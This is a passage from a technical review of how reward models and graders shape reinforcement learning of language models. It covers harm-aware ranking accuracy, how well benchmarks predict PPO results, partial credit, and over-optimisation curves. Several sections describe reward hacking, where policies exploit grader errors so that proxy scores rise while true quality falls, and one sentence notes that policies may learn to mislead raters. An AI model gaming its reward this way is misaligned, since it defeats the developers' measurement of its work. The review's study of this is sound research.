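The effect of a grading error also depends on how similar the outputs are, which Shang and colleagues represent by giving each output a feature vector. If the vectors for the best and mediocre answers overlap strongly, progress towards the mediocre answer also helps the policy learn the best one. Scoring the mediocre answer −1 can then prevent the policy from ever reaching the best answer. If the vectors point in opposing directions, the policy has more difficulty moving from the mediocre answer to the best one, and in some cases it never does.

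An error can also change class during training. A bad answer scored 0.3 gains probability while the policy's average score is 0, but loses it once the average passes 0.3.

### What the proofs assume

The theory covers a single prompt and a finite set of outputs. The policy is a *linear softmax policy*, in which each output's logit is the inner product of its fixed feature vector and the parameters. Training follows gradient flow, with exact gradients and no KL penalty. Real language models train on many prompts and learn their features during training. The team repeated the five-output simulation with sampled gradients and saw the same stalling.

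The theorem on mediocre answers also has strict numerical conditions. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best answer must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad answers must have a combined probability between 4% and 8%. The policy must therefore already write the mediocre answer more than 90% of the time. The simulated policies wrote it only half of the time, so the theorem did not cover them, but they still got stuck.

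By the theorem, the mediocre answer can delay learning for arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. However, the minimum time with accurate scores grows only slightly faster than the maximum time with the error. The best answer's starting probability has to fall by a factor of 10¹³ for the ratio between these bounds to increase tenfold. The proof therefore establishes that beneficial errors exist, but it can't be used to predict how much time they would save in practice.

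### Harm-aware ranking accuracy

Developers rarely know the ground truth reward of every output, so they cannot sort all of a grader's errors into these classes. They can still identify some errors that are probably benign. Shang and colleagues use this to define *harm-aware ranking accuracy*. For pairs of a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, it is

$$\mathrm{HAcc}(r_P)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathbb{1}\Big[r_P(x,y^-)<\max\big\{r_P(x,y^+),\,\bar V_P(x)\big\}\Big]$$

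where V̄_P(x) is the average score of several outputs that the policy itself writes for the prompt. The team used ten. The measure counts a pair as correct if the worse answer scores below either the better answer or the policy's average.

Suppose a grader scores a good answer 0.1 and a bad one 0.3. If the policy's own answers average 0.5, the measure counts the pair as correct, because training would push the policy away from the bad answer anyway. If they average 0.2, the same pair counts as an error.

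One grader can therefore have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy, even on a fixed set of pairs. But a grader that scored every answer in the test set below the policy's average would get 100% even if it ranked no pair correctly. The measure also does not count cases in which the grader scores an excellent answer too low for the policy to learn it.

### Thirteen reward models and four policies

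To test the measure, the team trained four small policies with each of 13 public reward models, using RLOO on about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts. ArmoRM was again the gold grader, and each result is an average of three runs. The team measured accuracy on pairs from the training prompts, so each reward model's plain accuracy is the same for all four policies.

The table shows rank correlations, calculated from the team's published averages, between each measure and the rise in the gold score. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the graders in the same order as the training results. The last two columns show how much of the best available gain a developer would miss by choosing the grader that scores highest on that measure.

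| Policy | Plain accuracy | Harm-aware | Harm-aware, weighted | Gain missed, plain | Gain missed, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 0.12 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy did clearly better than plain accuracy on the two Llama policies, where it picked the best grader for each. On OLMo, its correlation was still negative, and it picked a worse grader than plain accuracy did. On Qwen, it changed almost nothing, because the untuned model's own answers apparently scored so low that hardly any error fell below their average. All the correlations are weak. With 13 graders, a correlation would have to reach about 0.56 to make chance an unlikely explanation.

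Correlations also don't show the most striking result, which is that the best grader for one policy lowered the gold score of two others. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ordered 82.8% of the pairs correctly, which put it in the middle of the 13 graders. It raised OLMo's gold score by 0.281, more than any other grader did, but lowered the gold score of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.945 and that of Qwen by 0.969. Every other grader raised the gold scores of both Llama and Qwen.

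The failures also appeared when a GPT model, instead of the gold grader, compared answers from before and after training. It chose the trained model's answers in only 0.9% of cases for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, compared with 62.8% for OLMo. These results are much stronger evidence that a grader's value depends on the policy than the modest differences between public graders in the earlier experiments by Razin and colleagues.

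Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the problem with InternLM2-1.8B-Reward. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this reward model scored 85.0%, the same as Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which raised the gold score by 0.389. The 500 pairs probably contained few answers like the ones the policy learned to write.

### Why weighting by probability did not help

If errors on improbable outputs are benign, a measure that gives more weight to probable outputs should predict training better. The team tested this by weighting each pair of answers by the probabilities the policy assigns to them. Weighting raised the correlation on OLMo, lowered it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen, and barely changed it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The team concludes that errors on improbable outputs are not the main reason accuracy predicts training so poorly.

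This result is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that only a policy's likely outputs matter. But the test is weak, because other models wrote the answers and the policy might never produce any of them. Weighting can change how much each answer counts, but it can't add answers to the set.

The weights also vary much less than the real probabilities. The team used an average probability per token to keep the weights of long answers from being close to zero. Take two 200-token answers with average probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 per token. Their weights differ by a factor of 1.25, but the policy is about 10¹⁹ times as likely to write the first as the second. A better test would measure the grader's errors on answers sampled from the policy.

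### When partial credit helps

The theory also bears on whether a verifier should reward partly correct answers, a common design choice. Shang and colleagues added two formatting instructions to each of 4,000 prompts and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. In one dataset, for example, the response had to start with a verb and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. One grader gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, while the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

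Suppose a prompt contains an easy and a hard instruction, and a policy follows only the easy one in 60% of its answers, both in 1% and neither in 39%. If each instruction followed earns half a point, the average score is 0.31. The pull of each kind of answer, which is its frequency multiplied by how far its score is above the average, is 0.114 for half-correct answers and 0.007 for fully correct ones. With pass-or-fail scores, only fully correct answers have a positive pull.

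The results broadly fit this arithmetic. When one instruction was noticeably easier for the policy at the start, partial credit could teach it only that instruction, while pass-or-fail scores could teach it both. When the policy initially followed the two instructions about equally often, both graders tended to work well. The same pattern appeared with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

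Two other pairs of instructions were important exceptions. Under partial credit, Qwen3-1.7B quickly learned both instructions in each pair, although one was much easier at the start. Pass-or-fail scores did not work for one of these pairs.

Pass-or-fail scores were also unreliable in the main Qwen3-1.7B experiment. The policy learned both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest, because training with these scores depends on sampling a fully correct answer often enough. The team sampled 96 answers per prompt. If 1% of answers are fully correct, 62% of groups of 96 contain at least one, but if only 0.1% are, 9% of groups do.

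Other researchers have found stronger reasons to give partial credit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a mathematics run with pass-or-fail scores in which 70% of steps had no gradient, and recommends graded scores as the remedy. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which models drew boxes around objects in photographs. Models trained to pass a fixed accuracy threshold did well near that threshold but worse at stricter ones, because a barely acceptable box received the same reward as a nearly perfect one.

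Developers can also change the grader during a run. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work on policies that at first almost never produced a fully correct answer. Those policies did better when training began with partial credit and later switched to pass-or-fail scores than when it used pass-or-fail scores throughout.

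## Whether benchmark scores predict training results

A developer needs outputs from the policy to measure reward variance or harm-aware accuracy. Looking up a reward model's score on a public benchmark is much easier, and it would be enough if the reward model's quality did not depend on the policy it trains. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by training policies with different reward models and comparing the results with the benchmark scores. The scores are good at predicting how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. They are much worse at predicting training results, although they do identify very poor reward models.

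### Early experiments

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reversing a different share of the preferences in each one's training data. Each model served as the gold grader for the other nine, which were treated as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's ranking accuracy on RewardBench and how much of the available gain in gold score was achieved by optimizing against the proxy. The correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

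The team also worked out what accuracy would mean if a grader's errors were pure noise. Suppose the grader's score is the ground truth reward plus an independent random error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_r and σ. If one output scores higher than average, only a fraction d of the extra score reflects real quality, and accuracy determines that fraction:

$$d=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2},\qquad \mathrm{acc}=\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

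Half of the extra score is real at 75% accuracy, and about nine-tenths is real at 90%. If graders all followed this curve, a single benchmark could rank them correctly for every policy, because the least noisy grader would always be the best. But some of the team's reward models were far from the curve. Among pairs with similar accuracy, the gold score hardly fell for some as n grew and clearly fell for others. These graders' errors probably followed patterns that best-of-n could exploit.

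Wen and colleagues conclude from one of their tests that sampling from the policy may be unnecessary when evaluating reward models, but the test could hardly have detected that a reward model suits one policy better than another. They replaced the answers in RewardBench with answers from one model at a time. With the policy's own answers, the rank correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the original answers and 0.53 to 0.60 for answers from three other models. For best-of-n, the correlation was lower with the policy's own answers than with the originals (0.64 against 0.75). The test used only one policy, and the reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong, so the worse ones were probably worse on every model's outputs.

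*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* used human votes instead of a gold grader. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine leading reward models each picked preferred and rejected answers. The team trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices with DPO, a method that learns directly from such pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes. The results had a correlation of 0.77 with scores on the team's new benchmark and correlated negatively with RewardBench scores. Four of the nine trained copies were rated slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error.

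With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures, which makes it more likely that one would correlate well by chance. The correlation reached 0.80 when the team gave more weight to the categories in which each reward model was weakest. That would make sense if a policy exploits any weakness it finds in the reward model.

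*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tried to make benchmark scores more predictive by using harder pairs of answers. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most pairs, so a grader could not succeed by recognising the stronger model. Some pairs matched a plain correct answer with a wrong one that had more detail or better formatting. Across four reward models, the correlation between benchmark scores and the performance of policies trained with PPO was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The reported p-value of 0.07 implies 12 data points, presumably from four reward models on three kinds of task, and four reward models are too few to establish much.

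The Qwen team at Alibaba wrote in the Qwen2.5 technical report that a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not necessarily produce a better model in training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on Nvidia's reasoning models, calls RewardBench a useful proxy but not always a predictive one. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), training with a reward model from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard improved a policy on three tests but made it worse on IFEval and FollowBench, which measure how well a model follows instructions.

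### Choosing among 16 answers

Malik and colleagues ran the largest comparison, using RewardBench 2 scores to predict both best-of-n and PPO results. For best-of-n, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. Scores on the mathematics portion of the benchmark predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

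This result also depended on the policy. The team tried three stronger policies, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but so many of their answers were correct that the choice of reward model mattered less. Reward models that did well on one test no longer tended to do well on the others. The team therefore kept the weaker policy, whose answers varied more in quality. The figure of 0.87 describes a favourable case, and a high benchmark score may make less difference for a developer with a stronger policy.

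### Seventeen reward models in PPO

The team then trained the same policy with 17 reward models of its own. Before training, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. The table groups the reward models by starting model and training data. "Matching prompts" means their training data included the prompt collection used in PPO. The two columns on the right cover different sets of tests, so their scores are not comparable.

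| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, low benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark score made no visible difference to the trained policy's average. The reward model with the lowest score, 49.8, produced a policy that averaged 60.2, and the one with the highest score produced a policy that averaged 59.8.

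The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores, but they raised the policy's average by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the nine in the first row. One of the weak Tulu-based reward models, which scored 41.4, improved the policy as much as the best Llama-based one, which scored 69.5.

Without the three weak reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7. That number depends heavily on which reward models the team included, so it shouldn't be taken as a general rule. Still, a developer who picked the top scorer from these 17 would have gained almost nothing from training.

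### Why best-of-n and training disagree

Of the 17 reward models, the Llama-based ones were the best at picking answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT in the best-of-n tests, yet they trained that same policy poorly. They could evidently rank its answers, at least on those prompts, so testing their ranking accuracy on the policy's own outputs before training might not have revealed the problem.

Part of the explanation may be the spread of scores, which Razin and colleagues proved affects training but not best-of-n. Another part may be how far each method moves from the starting policy. All 16 candidates in best-of-16 come from that policy, and the KL divergence of the selected answers from it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 when n is 16. PPO has no such limit. As the policy changes, it can produce outputs that it almost never wrote before, and the reward model may score these inaccurately.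 In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), for example, a reasoning judge's ratings of the policy kept rising while a gold judge's ratings fell.

Wen and colleagues found a related difference when they sorted test answers by gold score. Best-of-n results were easiest to predict from pairs with one middling and one poor answer, while PPO results were easiest to predict from pairs with one excellent and one middling answer. They attribute this to PPO pushing the policy further, so that more of the grader's comparisons during the run are between good answers. If so, a benchmark full of obvious mistakes would predict best-of-n results better than training results.

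Training also lets a mistake on one prompt affect the answers to others, because every prompt changes the same parameters, whereas a bad choice in best-of-n affects only one answer. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Accuracy on safety pairs predicted the PPO results in mathematics better, with a correlation of 0.31.

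### Does a reward model need the same lineage as the policy?

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for policy-gradient training should start from a model of the same lineage as the policy. The mismatched models in their experiment, Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. If a mismatch between such closely related models can cause a problem, mixing Llama with Qwen or Gemma should be at least as risky.

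The experiment rules out several other explanations. All 17 reward models used the same tokenizer, which splits text into units. The gap remained when the team reduced the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325. Four other sets of benchmark scores were just as misleading about PPO results, so the problem was not specific to RewardBench 2.

Differences in training data can't explain the gap either. Two Tulu-based reward models and one Llama-based one were trained on the same preference data, with the same learning rate and one pass through the data. Policies trained with the Tulu-based models averaged 59.5 and 60.3, while the policy trained with the Llama-based one averaged 56.4. With a larger mix of data, policies averaged 60.4 with a Tulu-based reward model and 54.5 and 55.8 with two Llama-based ones.

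But the team trained only one policy. Llama-based reward models might do badly in PPO with any policy, in which case lineage would not explain the result. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both kinds of reward model would help settle this. If lineage matters, the Llama-based ones should do better.

The cause could also be the scale or spread of the scores, since a modest change in the KL penalty would not correct a large difference in either. Another possible cause is the extra network PPO uses to predict the score an output will receive. Developers often start that network as a copy of the reward model. If the copy is a poor starting point, it could disrupt training even if the reward model's scores are good.

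A preference for familiar text is a less likely cause. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked answers from eight models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its relatives slightly higher than other reward models did. If a Tulu-based reward model added the same bonus to everything the Tulu policy wrote, the bonus would cancel out when training compared each score with the average.

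Another possible explanation for the worse results with mismatched prompts is that the two reward models in that group had not seen the policy's own answers. They learned from Skywork's preference data, which comes from existing public datasets. The Tulu preference data has different prompts, but it also includes answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT.

Two other experiments make that plausible. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used AI judges to train a policy, Qwen3-1.7B. Each judge had learned from the outputs of a Llama 3 model, Qwen3-8B or the policy itself. All the judges improved on held-out examples of the kind they had learned from, but those trained on other models' outputs did not improve the policy. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) used reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to train Qwen3-8B-Base. The policy's win rate was 26.8% when the reward model had learned from the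 policy's own answers, and 22.4% when it had learned from excellent answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training the reward model on both raised the win rate to 30.7%, but did not improve the policy's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers.

Reward models have also clearly improved policies from other families. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a series of reward models called POLAR. The average score over 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 56.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 64.5 to 70.5 for Qwen2.5-32B. The POLAR models can hardly share a lineage with both Llama and Qwen. However, they have an advantage over ordinary reward models because they compare each output with a reference answer.

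In the Chatbot Arena experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward raised the rating of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1178 to 1204, while a Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 left it at 1176. The experiment used DPO, which depends only on which answers a reward model prefers and samples no new outputs during training, so it is more like best-of-n than PPO. But policy-gradient training with the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested also improved policies from other model families.

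Training can therefore succeed without a shared lineage. Performance dropped considerably with the mismatch in the RewardBench 2 experiment, but the evidence doesn't show whether lineage was the cause or how often other developers should expect the same drop.

### A newer benchmark and one unusual grader

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 questions has two answers of good general quality, but only one meets the user's own criteria. To test whether the benchmark predicts training results, the team used six reward models with one small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. An AI judge scored the policy's answers against each user's criteria. Without a reward model, the policy averaged 0.136.

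| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. With only six reward models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to make chance an unlikely explanation, so the data don't support Ma and colleagues' claim that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts training results.

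The low correlation comes almost entirely from InternLM2-1.8B, which was the least accurate of the six reward models but trained the second-best policy. Without it, the correlation for PPO would be 0.90. In experiments by Shang and colleagues, the same reward model helped one policy and damaged two others, and accuracy also did not predict its effect.

The six reward models ranked in nearly the same order under best-of-n and PPO, with a correlation of 0.94, a much closer match than in the RewardBench 2 experiment. Trying each reward model on the policy's own answers therefore predicted the PPO ranking far better than the benchmark did. However, it did not predict whether a reward model would help in PPO, since all six improved the policy's answers in best-of-n but two made the policy worse in PPO, which the team ran without a KL penalty.

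Unstable training may explain some of these differences. After PPO with the largest Skywork model, the policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on society questions. The team's confidence intervals cover benchmark accuracy, not the variation between training runs. Still, none of the six reward models belongs to the Qwen family, and two more than doubled the policy's score.

Other recent work takes its test answers from the policy. *RLAnything* (2026) has the policy attempt each task 16 times, then checks reward models against the final outcome and a stronger model's judgments of individual steps. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) samples 16 answers to each of 200 prompts and uses them to predict how a policy will respond to a changed reward model. A developer has to repeat either procedure for each policy, so neither produces a single leaderboard.

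### What a general benchmark is good for

A general benchmark can quickly screen out very poor reward models. Malik and colleagues deliberately made some bad reward models by reversing preferences in the training data. The worst scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far worse than guessing, and training with it using PPO lowered the policy's average score from 54.1 to 38.0. Another scored about 22 and left the policy almost unchanged. Running the benchmark on an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes.

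The right cutoff is harder to determine, because none of the 17 reward models scored between 41.4 and 49.8 and the weakest were artificial. A strict cutoff can also reject a useful grader. For example, a developer who required 60% accuracy on Personalized RewardBench would have discarded InternLM2-1.8B.

For best-of-n, a benchmark can do more than screen reward models, especially if its tasks resemble the ones users will bring. For policy-gradient training, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model. Their results support starting from a suitable model, but provide little evidence that developers should seek the highest score. Among the nine Tulu-based reward models with matching prompts, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, but the policies trained with them scored within 1.2 points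 of each other.

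## What happens to a grader as the model trains against it

Testing a grader on the policy's own outputs before training is better than relying on a public benchmark, but it measures the grader's accuracy only at the start. By step 1,000, the policy may often write answers that it almost never wrote at step 0. For measuring the grader's accuracy, the policy is then effectively a different model, even though the grader's parameters haven't changed.

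Training against a grader makes high-scoring outputs more common, including bad ones that the grader overrates. It also removes the bad outputs that the grader recognises as bad. Both effects increase the share of remaining errors that the grader misses.

### A worked example

Model W from the earlier example writes 40% correct answers, 54% obvious errors and 6% polished errors. Suppose a reward model scores obvious errors 0 and correct answers 1, but gives polished errors 1.2 because it slightly overvalues tidy notation. The training objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution, which multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the score and λ the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller λ lets the policy move further from model W.

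| Penalty weight λ | KL divergence | Average score | Correct answers | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.47 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 71% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 75% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 47% | under 1% |
| 0.05 | 2.26 | 1.18 | 11% | under 1% |

When λ is 0.3, the policy is right 75% of the time, close to the best it can do with this grader. Yet the grader's ranking accuracy on the policy's outputs has already fallen from 90% to 14%, largely because training has removed the errors that were easy to rank. So a fall in the grader's accuracy doesn't prove that training has gone wrong.

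With a weaker penalty, the policy replaces correct answers with polished errors. The average score keeps rising while the share of correct answers falls to 11%. A developer who watched only the scores would miss this over-optimisation. If the grader gave polished errors the same score as correct answers, the share of correct answers would instead rise towards 87% and stay there.

### The curves from 2022

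Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used GPT-3 models as policies and a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold grader. The gold grader labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold grader scored those policies.

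They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n and for reinforcement learning with PPO, the change in the gold score fits

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β an earlier and steeper decline. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Under the best-of-n formula, the whole gain disappears at twice the peak's value of d, or four times its KL divergence.

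Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

Over-optimisation occurred even though the reward models had learned from pairs of answers written by the policy as it was at the start. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

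The decline also shows that the graders' errors included more than the independent noise that Wen and colleagues analysed. Such noise would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it.

Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is evidence that a more capable policy doesn't always exploit a grader faster. However, both policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, so the result is only weak evidence about policies from different families.

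Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The penalty did not raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. PPO also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit found with best-of-n does not carry over to PPO.

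### What later work added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, even though they use no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted GPT-4's judgments of the policies well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

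Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their mathematical model, the gain in ground truth reward from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K is no more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K gives the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues observed. The other part is a ceiling set by the data: M comparisons can include at most 2M different answers, and the best of N normally distributed answers is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

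The ceiling rises slowly as the number of comparisons grows. If p is 1%, going from 100,000 to a million comparisons raises it by only 14%, from 3.9σ to 4.5σ, and raises the KL divergence that the data can support by about 2.3. Moving the policy past the divergence the data can support brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold grader and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. Those experiments used best-of-n and direct reweighting of a policy's outputs, so they don't test whether the formula holds in policy-gradient training. The formula also describes a plateau rather than a decline. It assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality, so the ceiling need not apply if they collect new comparisons as the policy improves.

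### Similar in best-of-n, different in PPO

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared reward models trained on answers that raters disagreed about. One standard model learned from the share of raters who preferred each answer, and another from the majority vote alone. A third, the Gaussian model, predicted an average score and a variance for each answer. The team also trained "two-anchor" versions of the Gaussian model, with extra labels showing whether each answer passed a low and a high quality threshold.

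The first three reward models performed similarly when they picked the best of several answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. When the same policy was trained with PPO, gold scores soon fell with the majority-vote and Gaussian models but remained stable with the two-anchor models. RewardBench scores did not predict this difference. The majority-vote model scored 75.9%, while the standard model that learned from vote shares scored 71.7%.

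The team attributes the decline to reward hacking. A difference in scale may also have contributed. A reward model trained on majority votes produces wider gaps between scores, which makes a fixed KL penalty relatively weaker, so the policy may have moved further. The two-anchor models also had more information, since their extra labels came from a strong public reward model or from DeepSeek judges.

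### A frozen grader that stayed accurate

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports the opposite result with a grader built on a 27-billion-parameter language model. The grader reads a solution and gives the probability that its final answer is correct. A grader is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often answers are correct, so about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct. The team calibrated the grader by fitting two parameters on 1,024 answers from four models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They then froze it and used it to train a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B.

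When the run's 25,600 answers were grouped by score, the grader's probabilities differed from the policy's actual accuracy by an average of 0.074. A more conventional judge based on the same language model differed by 0.141. The calibrated grader's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. The policy's score on MATH500, a set of math problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%.

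Good calibration may not be what prevented over-optimisation. The conventional judge was less well calibrated, but its rewards also stayed below the policy's true accuracy, and the policy trained with it reached 75.5%. Neither judge seems to have had a weakness that the policy could find in 100 steps.

The grader's calibration failed when the team switched to harder training problems. On 1,758 problems that the policy mostly got wrong, the grader's average probability that an answer was correct was 0.28, while the true accuracy was 0.17. The share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout that run, so the overconfidence came from the choice of hard problems, not from changes in the policy during training. The policy still improved, to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained on the same problems with the answer key.

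### What might explain the difference

This grader remained reliable, while two of the graders that Fang and colleagues tested did not. The amount of training doesn't obviously explain the difference, since their PPO experiments used 20,000 prompts and the Qwen3 run produced 25,600 answers. But these counts don't measure how far each policy moved, and the Qwen3 run may have ended before over-optimisation would have begun.

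The grader's strength relative to the policy is a more plausible explanation. The mathematics grader had about 16 times as many parameters as its policy, while the graders in the PPO experiments had about three times as many. This explanation fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models allow higher gold scores.

The task was also different. A mathematics problem has a definite answer, so the policy can earn a high score from a good grader only by solving the problem or writing a convincing wrong solution. A general reward model scores many kinds of quality, which gives the policy more ways to gain points without improving. The direction of the grader's errors probably matters too, because a grader that is slightly too strict overrates fewer outputs, which leaves fewer for the policy to find.

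None of these experiments varied the factors separately. A useful test would be to train a much stronger policy with the same mathematics grader, or to continue the Qwen3 run for thousands of steps.

### New labels for current outputs

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more of the original data may not prevent drift. A reward model usually can't match human preferences on every possible output, so training fits it best to the kinds of outputs in its data. So even with unlimited data from step 0, the reward model parameters that work best for the policy at step 0 generally differ from those that work best for a later policy.

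The most direct remedy is to pause training, ask raters to compare pairs of outputs from the current policy, and retrain the reward model with the new comparisons before resuming. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human judgment, each round of 10,000 comparisons would cost at least $10,000. The labels may also get worse as training goes on, if the policy learns to write answers that mislead raters.

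AI-generated labels are cheaper, but retraining a reward model on current outputs is of little use if the labels are poor. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method that does this retraining with synthetic labels, and it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons. In one of them, a summarisation task with Qwen2.5-1.5B, its win rate was 72.8%, compared with 80.5% for PPO.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps adapting a reward model, originally trained on other models' answers, to the policy's latest responses without needing labels for them. In the paper's PPO experiment, the policy learned faster and achieved a higher true reward than with a fixed reward model.

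### Reweighting old labels

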